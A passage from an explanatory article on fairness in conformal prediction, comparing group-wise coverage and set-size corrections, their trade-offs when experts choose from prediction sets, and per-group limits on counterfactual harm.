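Women have larger sets in both occupations but smaller ones overall. Enlarging women's sets to equalise the overall sizes would therefore widen the gap within each occupation. On the biographies data, with the simplest score, Gao and colleagues counted 20 such reversals across occupations and coverage levels. Only two remained after they reweighted the data so that the model's outputs had a similar distribution for women and men.

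Coverage has the same weakness. Even with separate thresholds for women and men, coverage in the worst-affected occupation differed by 16.1 percentage points. Calibrating every combination of gender and occupation separately would leave few cases for each threshold. Gao and colleagues instead adjusted the scores within each occupation, raising them for the gender with higher coverage and lowering them for the other, then calibrated women and men separately. This cut the worst gap to 9.0 points and kept the coverage guarantee for each gender, while the average set grew by only 0.01 labels. A version aimed at set size barely changed the worst gap in size on the same data, from 0.065 to 0.063 labels. If a group's overall coverage stays fixed, any gain in one occupation requires a loss in another, which limits what such corrections can achieve. The study measured only the sets, so it doesn't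 show whether the correction makes anyone's decisions fairer.

*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes a different standard that requires equal coverage across groups for people with the same true outcome. In its example of predicting income, a method that equalised overall coverage covered about 65% of low-income men but 55% of low-income women. The paper proves that its standard and Equalized Coverage can't both hold perfectly.

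### The cost of equal sizes

Equalising set sizes usually lowers coverage for the harder group because it removes labels from that group's sets. In the language-model study, however, label-clustered sets on images had smaller gaps between groups than marginal sets in both size (0.36 labels compared with 0.74) and coverage (7.5 points compared with 10.7). The label-clustered sets averaged 2.9 labels, compared with 2.6 for the marginal sets. A better model for the harder group would also shorten that group's sets without reducing coverage. Romano and colleagues hope that unequal lengths will prompt this kind of improvement.

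When designers can't avoid the trade-off, it matters whether people may choose a label outside the set. The trial tested only lenient use, which allows this. Under strict use, the expert is certain to be wrong whenever the set omits the right label. Suppose the harder group's sets have three labels and 90% coverage, and the expert picks the right label 75% of the time when the set contains it. Accuracy under strict use is then 67.5%. If equalising set sizes cuts these sets to two labels and their coverage to 80%, the expert must pick correctly more than 84.4% of the time when the right label is in the set to do better than before. Shorter sets may make the choice easy enough for that, but the trial didn't test this.

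Requiring a minimum level of coverage for every group is therefore easier to justify under strict use, though equal coverage still doesn't ensure equal benefits. If experts working alone are right on 95% of cases in one group and 70% in another, strict use with 90% coverage must lower accuracy in the first group and may raise it in the second.

The limit on counterfactual harm described earlier fits this situation better, because it covers only cases where the expert had the right label and the list omits it. A hospital could apply the limit to each group separately, under the same assumption about how experts respond to shorter lists. It would need the experts' own answers on enough cases from every group. A 2% limit requires at least 49 calibration cases per group, even if the lists never omit a label that the expert had right.
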